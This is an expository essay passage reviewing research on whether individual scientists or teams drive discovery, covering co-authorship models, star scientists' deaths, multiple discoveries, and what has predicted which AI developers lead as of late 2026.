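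Adding contributions together rules out the dependence that Ahmadpoor and Jones found, in which a colleague is worth more to a strong scientist than to a weak one. A more flexible version of the method assumes that people belong to a few types, such as low, middle and high impact, and estimates the results of each combination. With three types, there are six possible pairs. A person's likely type depends on the types of their co-authors, which depend on the types of their own co-authors, and so on through the whole network. An exact calculation would be impractical, so the method uses an approximation that treats each person's type as independent of everyone else's.

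### Inventors and their companies

Some of the strongest evidence for the importance of individuals comes from patents. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2021) used 37 years of US patent data to compare the contributions of inventors and their employers. The data covered more than 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to Cabral and Hegde in *Why Are Workers at Some Companies More Innovative Than Others?* The 2021 paper estimated that inventors' human capital, the knowledge and skill they bring with them, was 5 to 10 times as important as their firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produced more than others. Firm capabilities include a company's culture, its incentives and the way it organises work.

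This suggests that inventors who change employers should mostly maintain their past level of output. Suppose an inventor one standard deviation above average produces twice as much as the average inventor. If the variance between inventors is 5 to 10 times the variance between firms, a firm one standard deviation above average would raise output by only about 25% to 35%.

The result doesn't mean that inventors could do as well without a company, because everyone in the data worked for a listed US corporation. If all these companies had equally good laboratories, laboratories would explain none of the differences between inventors, even if nobody could invent anything without one. The comparison is therefore a better guide to a move between two large companies than to a move from one to a start-up with no equipment.

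An inventor who leaves excellent colleagues at one company and finds equally good ones at the next will keep producing good patents, and some of the credit belongs to the colleagues. So individuals can matter much more than firms even if they depend heavily on the people they work with.

### Stars and the people around them

A much smaller study compared stars directly with their teams. *Is scientific discovery driven by great individuals or by great teams?* (Mindruta, 2024) describes research on 555 invention disclosures, the legal documents in which university scientists report new inventions to their employer. The disclosures came from one American university with a well-known medical school and date from 1988 to 1999. Of the 1,003 scientists involved, 248 led teams and 30 were stars, defined as being among the 5% most cited researchers in the world.

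Mindruta and her co-authors modelled how leaders and collaborators choose each other. For each collaboration with a star, they then calculated how much research impact it would lose if the next-best match replaced the star, and how much if the next-best match replaced the rest of the team. The star was harder to replace in 14.3% of the collaborations, and the team was harder to replace in 9.5%. In the remaining collaborations, roughly three quarters of the total, neither was clearly harder to replace.

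This is evidence that stars contribute to their teams' success but are not usually the main reason for it. The numbers depend on who else was available. A brilliant scientist at a university with several others like them would look easy to replace, because the next-best match would be nearly as good. The replacements were also only simulated, and 30 stars at one university are a small sample.

Mindruta recommends that institutions hiring a star help the star's team move too. The results support this, since most of the stars were in collaborations where both sides would be hard to replace. There is better evidence on the separate question of what happens to colleagues when a star dies.

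### Tracing who did what

All these methods infer people's contributions from results. Observing who did the work would be better, and many journals now ask authors to state who did what. But authors write these statements themselves, often supervised by the most senior person on the paper.

In *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams Revealed Through 1.6 Million LaTeX Files*, Pei, Yang and Wu (2025) inferred which members of a team helped write a paper. LaTeX is a typesetting system popular in mathematics, physics and computer science. Its users often define macros, which are personal abbreviations for symbols or commands they need repeatedly, and reuse them from paper to paper. If a new paper contains a macro that one of its authors has used before, that author probably wrote some of it.

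One of the papers, by Huber and Lindner, contained 8 macros from Huber's earlier papers and 40 from Lindner's, so the method credited Huber with a sixth of the writing and Lindner with the rest. Pei and colleagues did the same for 730,914 papers. They compared some of the results with 469 contributions that authors had reported. Of the people the method identified as writers, 87% were also listed as writers in the authors' statements, and the method found 71% of those listed. Editing records are a more independent check, but the team had them for only two papers. The correlation between the method's ranking of contributors and the ranking from those records was 0.6.

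First authors did the most writing overall and concentrated on technical sections such as methods and results. Last authors, who are often the most senior, put more of their effort into introductions and discussions. This fits the common view that a junior researcher carries out the work and a senior one frames the question.

Which part of the work a person did matters for forecasting. Someone who has only carried out other people's ideas may have an excellent record and still struggle to choose a good problem. A senior scientist who chooses problems well but has not run an experiment for 20 years may struggle to do the work without a team.

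Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherently favours experienced authors. A student writing a first paper has no earlier macros to match, while a professor has hundreds, including some borrowed from former co-authors. The method also measures writing, especially of equations, so it can easily miss the person who built the apparatus.

### Who gets the credit

Recognition doesn't closely match who did the work. In *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025) studied 683 Nobel Prize-winning papers. Between the early 1900s and 2016, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.5 to 4.5, but the number of laureates stayed at about 1.1. The share of authors without a prize therefore rose from 27% to 76%. The paper announcing the detection of gravitational waves had about 1,000 authors, but only three people received the 2017 prize for that work.

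This affects the earlier tests that used Nobel laureates to judge how well citation measures identify great scientists. A measure does well on such a test if it finds the team members who became famous, and the other authors count as failures even if they contributed as much.

To study credit more widely, Yang and colleagues combined the macro data with an algorithm that estimates how other scientists divide the credit for a paper. It uses the other papers that people cite alongside that paper. Suppose a professor and a student write a paper together, and later authors usually cite it with one of the professor's solo papers. In a simplified version, the joint paper gives each of them half a point and the solo paper gives the professor one point, so the professor gets 75% of the credit and the student 25%, regardless of who did the work. In an earlier test on Nobel Prize papers with several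 authors, the algorithm gave the most credit to a laureate 81% of the time.

In two-person teams, first authors did almost exactly as much of the writing as last authors but got 8% less credit. In six-person teams, they did 42% more of the writing but got 13% less credit. Long experience predicted getting the most credit better than having done the most work did, and the advantage of experience was greater in larger teams.

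The comparison between experience and work is less secure than the rest. The algorithm gives credit for related earlier papers, and people with long careers have more of those, so some of their advantage comes from how the algorithm works. The macros are also an imperfect measure of who did most, which makes contribution look less important than it is. And if senior authors supply the ideas or the funding, some of their extra credit may be fair. But the macros probably understate what students do, so the gap between work and credit could be larger than estimated.

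A famous scientist's name on a large team's paper is weak evidence that the scientist was responsible for the breakthrough. Outsiders are likely to credit that scientist anyway, which can add to their cumulative advantage.

### Small, large and hierarchical teams

Team size also affects the kind of success a team has. Larger teams tend to develop recent, popular ideas and attract attention quickly. Smaller teams draw more on older work and are more likely to disrupt a field, though their success, if it comes, takes longer to be noticed. The contrast is greater among high-impact papers. Most of it appears when the same people move between small and large teams, so differences between the scientists who prefer each size can't fully explain it.

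Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, studied how teams share leadership. They used 89,575 reports of authors' contributions to identify who had led the research, for example by designing the study or writing the paper, and who had supported it by tasks such as collecting data. They calculated each team's lead ratio, the share of its members in leading roles. They also trained a model on these reports to estimate the ratio for another 16 million papers. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with the true values where both were available.

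Teams with a low ratio, which Xu and colleagues call tall, produced less novel work. Their leaders published more than the leaders of flat teams, while their supporting members published less. Part of a prolific leader's output may therefore depend on having many people supporting them. Tall teams have become more common. The share of papers with a ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015.

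Papers from tall teams also got more citations in their first ten years but fewer over 20 years. A forecaster of lasting influence should therefore expect somewhat less from the leaders of tall teams than their ten-year citation counts suggest.

Xu and colleagues found that the same person was more likely to produce disruptive work in a flat team than in a tall team of the same size. They also controlled for field and funding, but say the causes remain unclear. People may set up flat teams when they already have an unusual idea and tall ones when they know exactly what needs doing.

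### Teams of hundreds

These findings are hard to apply to the companies that build the most capable AI models. Ahmadpoor and Jones's main estimates cover teams of up to eight people, while a report on a frontier model may list hundreds of contributors. (AI systems now do some of the research too, which makes the credit even harder to divide.)

The formula gives odd results for such a team. If everyone in a team of eight has an index of 20 and someone with an index of 100 replaces one of them, the harmonic mean rises by 11%. In a team of 300, the same change raises it by less than 0.3%. By this calculation, hiring a star would make almost no difference to a large AI company.

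That conclusion would be too strong, because the formula treats all members alike. The person who decides how to train a model can affect everyone else's work, but someone who maintains one of its data sets usually can't. A long list of contributors rarely shows who made the important decisions. Following people between teams doesn't help either if a researcher has only worked in one large team, because it can't separate their contribution from their colleagues'. A successful model is therefore weak evidence about almost anyone on the list.

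## What happens when a leading scientist is lost

Sudden deaths and political dismissals remove scientists for reasons unrelated to how their work was going. They therefore give some evidence of whether the others on a project would have succeeded without one of its members, which even a complete account of who did what can't show. After such a loss, close collaborators tend to produce less for years. The scientist's field often recovers much faster, mostly because of people who had never worked with the scientist.

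### Why sudden losses are informative

Scientists usually stop working together for reasons connected with their work. A star may leave a laboratory because it has run out of ideas, or leave a partner whose results have got worse. If the partner then publishes less, it is hard to tell whether the star's departure caused the decline or resulted from it. A sudden death, such as a fatal heart attack at 55, avoids this problem because the partner's results didn't cause it.

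Researchers still have to estimate what would have happened if the scientist had lived, because people's output changes with age. They compare the change in output among scientists who lost a colleague with the change among similar scientists who did not, a method economists call difference in differences. Suppose the first group goes from 10 papers a year to 9, while the comparison group goes from 10 to 9.8. The loss then accounts for a drop of 0.8 papers a year, or about 8%. The method works only if output in both groups would otherwise have changed similarly. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether it changed similarly before the death.

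### The star's collaborators

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 American life scientists who died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. All were "stars", an elite of about 5% of the profession that the researchers selected by funding, citations, patents and honours. The researchers followed 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors at US medical schools and matched nearly all of them with co-authors of stars who had not died, pairing people with similar career ages, publication records and histories of working with their star.

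After the star's death, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group, with each paper weighted by how often its journal is cited. Excluding papers written with the star, their output fell by about 5%. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years and showed no sign of reversing. This timing doesn't fit grief well, since grief would probably have had its largest effect at the start.

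Unfinished joint projects can't explain most of this. Half of the co-authors had written only one paper with the star, and on average their last joint paper was nine years old. Money doesn't seem to explain it either. Output did not fall noticeably more among co-authors of stars who sat on grant panels or were unusually well funded. But co-authors who worked on much the same topics as the star lost roughly another tenth of their output. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though they call the evidence circumstantial.

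The average star in the data had 47 co-authors. If each lost 5% to 8% of their output, the total loss was roughly the normal output of two to four co-authors. A star's own citation record doesn't include this contribution to co-authors' output, so it can understate the star's importance as well as overstate it.

### Inventors who lose a partner

The death of an ordinary partner can also do lasting damage. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used US patent and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared about 14,000 co-inventors of those who died with about 13,000 co-inventors of their living matches.

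Eight years after the death, the survivors' citation-weighted patent output was 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, and their earnings were 4% lower. Both declines were gradual.

Most of the lost patents were ones the two would have produced together, and the survivors' other patenting fell much less. The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together intensively. Jaravel and colleagues argue that partners learn over time how to work with each other, and that a survivor can't quickly build the same relationship with somebody new. This is another reason a pair's joint successes can be a poor guide to what either would do with someone else.

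Inventors at the same company who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor patented slightly more than before, perhaps because they had better chances of promotion or more resources. Surviving co-inventors lost most when the dead inventor had been a high earner, and showed no clear loss when the dead inventor had earned much less than they did. The death of an inventor in the top 2% by citations had a much larger effect than average, but the overall result did not depend on these cases.

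The losses were smaller in Germany. In *Filling the Gap* (2022), Poege, Gaessler and colleagues matched 845 inventors who died unexpectedly at 60 or younger with living inventors of the same sex and similar age, productivity and field. Over the five years after a death, the remaining collaborators filed about 2% fewer patents a year than the comparison group, around a third of the American effect over the same period.

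The German effect came entirely from collaborators who worked for a different employer than the dead inventor. Their patents fell by nearly 5%. Collaborators with the same employer showed no decline, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 2%. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues suggest that the employer needed them to fill the gap and gave them better conditions or more resources in return.

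This explanation fits the American data less well. If employers generally made up for the loss, it should have been larger in partnerships between a university and a company, where the two inventors certainly had different employers. However, it was about as large there as in the whole American sample. The German result also doesn't show that the employers lost nothing, because it counts only the survivors' patents, not those the dead inventor would have produced.

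### What happens to the star's field

To find out how a star scientist's death affects a field, researchers have to follow people who never worked with the star. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* for 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Only about 40% of the deaths were sudden, but the main results were similar for sudden and expected deaths.

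The researchers took each paper from the five years before the death on which the star was the last author, usually the head of the laboratory. They used an algorithm to find other papers on the same subject by any author. The algorithm relies on words in titles and abstracts and on keywords that librarians assign, so it doesn't depend on who cites or works with whom. Each set of papers counted as one subfield. These subfields were narrow, with about 76 papers on average by the time of the death. The researchers compared them with about 31,000 similar subfields around stars who were still alive.

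After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the larger group's modest increase outweighed their steep decline:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%.

The direct estimate for the whole subfield was a 5.2% rise, but it was too uncertain to rule out no change. Other scientists had fully made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. That decline is much steeper here than in the earlier study, which counted all the collaborators' papers. The difference may be because many of them moved to other subjects, although the two samples also differ.

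The extra papers by people who had never worked with the star were unusually influential, as the table shows.

| Citation rank among papers from the same year | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero, but the increases in the other three are statistically clear. The increase in top papers is the best evidence in these studies that a field can keep producing breakthroughs without its leading figure.

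The new papers came mainly from outsiders who had not been active in the subfield while the star was alive, not from the star's established rivals. These outsiders worked on the field's central questions but cited newer research, mostly from outside the subfield. The increase was about 13% when the star was in the more cited half of the sample and about 4% otherwise. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They found little sign that stars kept people out deliberately, since only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a grant panel and only three had edited a journal. But when a star's former collaborators sat on grant panels, outsiders' output did not clearly rise.

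These figures don't show that science gains when a star dies. They exclude the stars' own papers, both for those who died and for those in the comparison group, so they don't account for the work the dead stars would have gone on to do. The newcomers also didn't publish more in total. They wrote more in the star's subfield and less elsewhere, so part of the recovery probably came from work that would otherwise have gone to other subfields. The increase was largest in subfields where the star's work had already been losing momentum, and small when the star died at an advanced age.

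The study covers only academic life science, where most laboratories are small and many people can enter a new subject. Azoulay and colleagues warn that insiders are more likely to take over in fields that need expensive, specialised equipment, and they leave open whether the results apply to industrial research.

### Dismissals and bombing in Germany

A department can have much more trouble than the field in recovering from the loss of a star. The clearest evidence comes from Germany, where the Nazi government dismissed scientists from the universities, most of them because they were Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses the dismissals and the bombing to compare how much science departments depended on people and on facilities. Some departments lost many more scientists or buildings than others, so the less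 affected departments served as the comparison group.

Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. If departments' output followed a bell curve, the loss of scientists would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and the loss of facilities would move it to about the 48th.

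A department that loses scientists will usually publish less at first. It is harder to explain why departments didn't recover once they could hire again. Waldinger found that losing stars did far more damage than losing other scientists, and his explanation is that stars attract other successful scientists. Losing a star therefore sets off cumulative advantage in reverse, because the department finds it harder to recruit good people, and their absence makes it less attractive to the next candidates.

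The explanation also fits the results of Waldinger's earlier *Peer effects in science*, which followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found no evidence that the number or quality of colleagues in a scientist's own department affected that scientist's output. However, losing an average co-author reduced a scientist's output by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, according to figures that Jaravel and colleagues quote from this research. So the departments' long decline probably had less to do with demoralisation among the scientists who remained than with the failure of others to join them.

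The war in Ukraine provides some similar evidence. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, conclude that Ukrainian research has declined since the Russian invasion more because of the loss of people than the loss of buildings and equipment.

Equipment can still matter, especially when it is hard to replace. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) points out that laboratories can easily replace basic equipment. A German chemistry department of the 1940s could replace much of what the bombs destroyed once it had the money. Much of today's research depends on particle accelerators and other machines that take years to build and that few institutions can afford. Losing 10% of such equipment could do far more lasting harm than losing 10% did then. Dependence on rare machines could also make people easier to replace, if a laboratory that has one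 can always find good scientists who want to use it.

### Loss to a group and loss to a field

The German departments declined for a long time, while the American subfields recovered within about five years. One reason is that a field is larger than a department. Suppose a field has 20 departments that each publish 50 papers a year. If one department loses a star and publishes 10 fewer papers a year as a result, its output falls by a fifth, but the field's falls by only 1%. The other 19 departments can make up the loss if each publishes about one extra paper every two years.

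Another reason is that a dismissed scientist can carry on elsewhere. The biochemist Hans Krebs lost his post in Freiburg in 1933 and moved to England, where he worked out the citric acid cycle, the central process by which cells release energy from food. He won a Nobel Prize for this in 1953. A death removes a scientist from the field as well as the university, so studies of deaths are a better guide to what a field loses.

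These differences make the word "irreplaceable" ambiguous. An employer may be unable to replace a scientist even if researchers elsewhere soon publish equally important work. Star scientists therefore matter more for predicting which university will lead a field than for predicting whether the field will advance.

A field that recovers after losing a star may still miss the discoveries the star would have made. Azoulay and colleagues counted influential papers, but the newcomers drew on different research, so their papers may well have contained different discoveries. The best evidence on whether anyone else would have made the star's discoveries comes from cases in which someone else made the same discovery.

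### Whether someone else would have got there

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. Robert Merton, who called them multiples, later examined 264 with Elinor Barber. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had four or more.

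Merton also recorded the time between the discoveries. About a fifth of the cases fell within one year and another 18% within two years, but in 34% the gap was ten years or more. The median gap was between two and ten years, so if the first discoverer had died young, the discovery would often have come several years later.

A list of multiples can't show directly how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries that only one person made. One can make a rough estimate by assuming that the number of people who make a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent, rare events. If the average number of discoverers is μ, the ratio of triple to double discoveries should be μ/3. Merton's figures then give

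μ = 3 × 51/179 ≈ 0.85.

With that average, about 37% of the discoveries that anybody makes would have at least one other independent discoverer.

The true chance that someone else would have made the discovery is probably higher, because scientists who hear that a problem has been solved usually stop working on it. Merton stressed this point and suspected that many apparently unique discoveries would have been multiples if an early announcement hadn't stopped other scientists' work. The simple model also predicts only about 13 cases with four or more discoverers, compared with the actual 34. Some discoveries seem nearly inevitable at a particular time, so a single average will overstate the chances for other discoveries. Historians are also more likely to notice multiples that led to a famous dispute, so the list isn't a random sample.

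Modern databases can preserve evidence of scientists who would otherwise be missing from the record. In *Scooped!*, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races to determine protein structures. Researchers submit their results to a shared database, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. If two teams submit the same structure before either result becomes public, both must have solved it independently. The teams that came second were only slightly less likely to publish, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. Without the winners, the field would still have had these structures, usually after a short delay.

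Michaël Bikard has looked for multiples across science by searching for papers that appeared at about the same time and that later authors nearly always cite together. This method has found hundreds of recent cases, but it can't show what share of all discoveries are multiples. Because it covers only papers published close together, it also can't show how long a field would typically wait for a second discoverer.

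Protein structures are also unusually likely to have a second discoverer, because everyone in the field can see which ones are worth solving and many laboratories have the necessary methods. A discovery that depends on asking a question nobody else has thought of is less likely to be made by someone else soon after. To estimate how much a scientist's death would delay a discovery, a forecaster therefore needs to know how many others are working on the same problem, which the scientist's own record can't show.

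Merton thought great scientists were important even though other people often made the same discoveries independently. He counted 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that others had also made. Nearly all of them would have been made without Kelvin, but it took about 30 people, several of them also great scientists, to match what he had done alone.

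## What has predicted the lead among AI developers

Forecasters usually judge which company will build the most capable AI models by its staff, its computing power, and how quickly rivals can copy it. The record up to December 2026 covers only a handful of companies over a few years. It suggests that computing power is a fair guide to which companies stay near the front but a poor guide to which one leads. Hiring famous researchers has been a weaker guide, and copying has kept recent leads short.

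### Who is ahead

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when it came out on 9 November 2026, up from the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 soon afterwards, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names these two models as the leaders.

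The order was different a month earlier, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. Gaps this small barely establish a ranking. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 at 72%.

The ranking also depends on the test. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed the older Claude Fable 5.1 in programming. It is therefore safer to identify a leading group than a single leader. By Epoch's scores, Anthropic and OpenAI are in that group and Google is not far behind.

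### Companies built around famous researchers

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest case of a company built on one researcher's record. Ilya Sutskever helped write the 2012 paper that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images, and later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist. He therefore has a long record of important work. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he left OpenAI in May 2024 and started the company a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, but published no research in its first two years.

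In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in Sutskever's company, SSI. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI still had no product and planned to use the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that by late August the company had raised $7 billion in all and seemed close to showing its first model. Some of the excitement came from a partner at one of SSI's investors, who had called an unnamed new model the most important release of the year. An investor's praise is weak evidence, and neither of the models that led the index in November was Sutskever's.

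Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several other well-known researchers. Within months it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, released that October, was a tool for adapting other developers' models to particular tasks. By the end of January 2026, three of the founders had left, one for Meta and two for OpenAI.

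Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven others, most of them researchers from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. About half of the twelve had left by mid-February 2026, the month SpaceX took over the company. xAI still kept releasing models, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) lists Grok 4.5 among the main releases of July 2026.

Meta tried to buy a team all at once. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group. It then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some on pay packages that the press put at over $100 million. In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1. Meta was competitive again by then, but it wasn't at the top of the index in the autumn.

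None of these four groups leads, but that is much less informative than it sounds. If each had a one in three chance of reaching the top by now, all four would fail about 20% of the time. If each had a one in ten chance, they would all fail about 66% of the time. Four failures therefore can't tell us much about which figure is closer, and even one in ten would be far better than the odds for an ordinary AI start-up. (These sums treat the four as independent, which they aren't quite, since they competed for the same people.)

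The choice of groups matters even more. Anthropic is also a company built around well-known researchers. Its founders left OpenAI and started it in 2021. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former head of research, and leading contributors to GPT-3 and to the work on how models improve with scale. Including Anthropic changes the count from no successes in four to one in five. People rarely list it with the others because it is now a large company, but leaving out a group because it succeeded is selection bias.

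Anthropic also took time, about three years from its founding, to release a model that beat OpenAI's best on many widely used tests. That model, Claude 3 Opus, came out in March 2024. Safe Superintelligence would reach the same age in mid-2027 and Thinking Machines Lab in early 2028.

Even with a long record of such companies, it would be hard to separate the founders' contribution from that of their funding, because famous founders raise more money. A fair test would compare these companies with groups that had as much funding but no famous researchers, and few such groups exist. The Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest. Hedge fund manager Liang Wenfeng funded it and staffed it largely with young graduates of Chinese universities, few of them known abroad. Its models surprised the industry in January 2025. This one example shows only that a group can get close to the front without famous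 researchers.

### Companies that lost them

OpenAI has lost more prominent researchers than almost any other AI company. Amodei's group left around the end of 2020, Sutskever in May 2024 and Murati that September. At the end of 2026, OpenAI's best model was still roughly tied for first place.

By contrast, the German science departments that lost their stars had still not recovered decades later. OpenAI could offer replacements high pay and a great deal of computing power, so the departures didn't put new people off in the way Waldinger describes. It also kept its code, data and trained models, whereas a university department usually keeps much less of what made the work possible when a professor leaves.

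But OpenAI's survival doesn't show that the losses did it no harm. One of the groups that left became its closest rival, so OpenAI might have had a clear lead if they had stayed. Unlike sudden deaths, the departures also weren't accidental. People may have left because they had finished what they wanted to do or because they disagreed about the company's direction.

Eight former Google researchers provide something closer to a controlled test, because one can choose them by their past breakthrough without looking at what came next. In 2017 they published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. It is one of the most cited papers in the history of science and surely their biggest hit. By 2023 all eight had left the company.

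"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors. Seven went on to found or co-found companies, none of which has a model at the top of the index. Some of those companies weren't trying to build one. Jakob Uszkoreit's designs medicines, and Illia Polosukhin's works on blockchains. The eighth author, Łukasz Kaiser, joined OpenAI and contributed to its reasoning models. In 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the seven founders, and two years later Google was close to the lead. It is unclear whether Shazeer was the reason, since Google also has thousands of other researchers and its own chips.

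These eight careers are broadly what the Q-model would predict. Several of the eight did important work afterwards, which few people in AI ever do, but none of them matched the transformer. Writing the transformer paper also didn't give any of them a lasting lead over companies that had only read it.

### Computing power

According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

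Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They concluded that the chips in operation have as much computing power as about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons. The true number could easily be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000.

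SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the capacity of the Inner Mongolia site. Even at the top of Cottier and Bye's range, it would have only an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Of the other Chinese sites they looked at closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed the Inner Mongolia site.

Computing power predicts the lead well among countries, since the companies at the top of the index are all American, but much less well among companies. SpaceX owns the largest data centre and makes the Grok models, but neither of the two leading models is a Grok. However, a single site is only a rough guide to the computing power a developer can use, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all spread their work over many sites, and companies can rent capacity to one another.

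When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google probably had more computing power and certainly had more celebrated AI researchers. It had also invented the transformer. A forecaster relying on either people or chips would have picked Google to lead, but Google spent much of the next two years catching up. OpenAI had decided earlier to bet heavily on training very large language models and to release one to the public, and a forecaster could not have learned this from a staff list or a chip count.

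Computing power, like a scientist's grants, is also partly a reward for past success. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion by August 2026, enough to buy a lot of chips. If we compare companies' chips and models in the same year, some of the apparent effect of chips on models will really be good models bringing in money for chips. It is more useful to compare computing power in one year with the ranking two or three years later, but few companies have been around long enough for that.

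People and computing power are also hard to separate because some inventions help more in larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain why AI models needed far less computing power to reach a given performance in 2023 than in 2012. They tested well-known inventions one by one in small models and found that together these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older design grows as models get larger.

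If that is right, a brilliant idea may be of little use to a group that can train only small models, and the group may not even notice that the idea is brilliant. A researcher who leaves a large company for a small one keeps the knowledge but loses the scale that made it valuable, as the scientist in the earlier example lost a well-equipped laboratory. This may be why Sutskever's company, which he set up to concentrate on research, has ended up raising money for a tenfold increase in chips.

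### How quickly rivals catch up

The best-documented recent case of copying involves reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Although OpenAI published little about how it had trained the model and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, other companies had their own reasoning models within months.

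| Developer | First reasoning model available to the public | Months after OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview, 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

These models weren't equally good, and the first versions from DeepSeek and Google were previews. DeepSeek's full version, R1, followed on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI's model. Some of the rivals had probably been working on similar ideas already, so the quick succession may partly reflect independent discovery rather than copying, though the distinction hardly matters to a forecaster. Three other companies followed within months, whereas the discoverers on Merton's list were typically years apart.

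DeepSeek also published its method and released R1's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so that anybody could download and run it. Comparing such open-weight models with closed ones gives a more systematic measure of the lag. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI, up from three months and 7 points in October 2025.

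Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. The British government's AI institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

All these figures need some care, because the time it takes to match a model can be measured only after somebody has matched it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026, using a different index. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, had already reached 60. The 3.4 months don't measure how long an open-weight model would need to reach 60. Companies may also use a model internally before they release it,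 in which case rivals are further behind than the release dates suggest.

Even so, the lag is short given how unequal the resources are. The strongest open-weight models of 2026, such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, are Chinese. According to Epoch, the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China, and new capacity is growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, China would take about 26 months to reach the current American total, but its developers' models are only about four months behind.

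Several things could explain the difference. Much of the computing power in the American total goes to running models for customers rather than training new ones, and Chinese companies have also used chips in other countries. But copying is probably a large part of the explanation. A group that follows knows which approach works before it starts, so it doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments, and it can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model.

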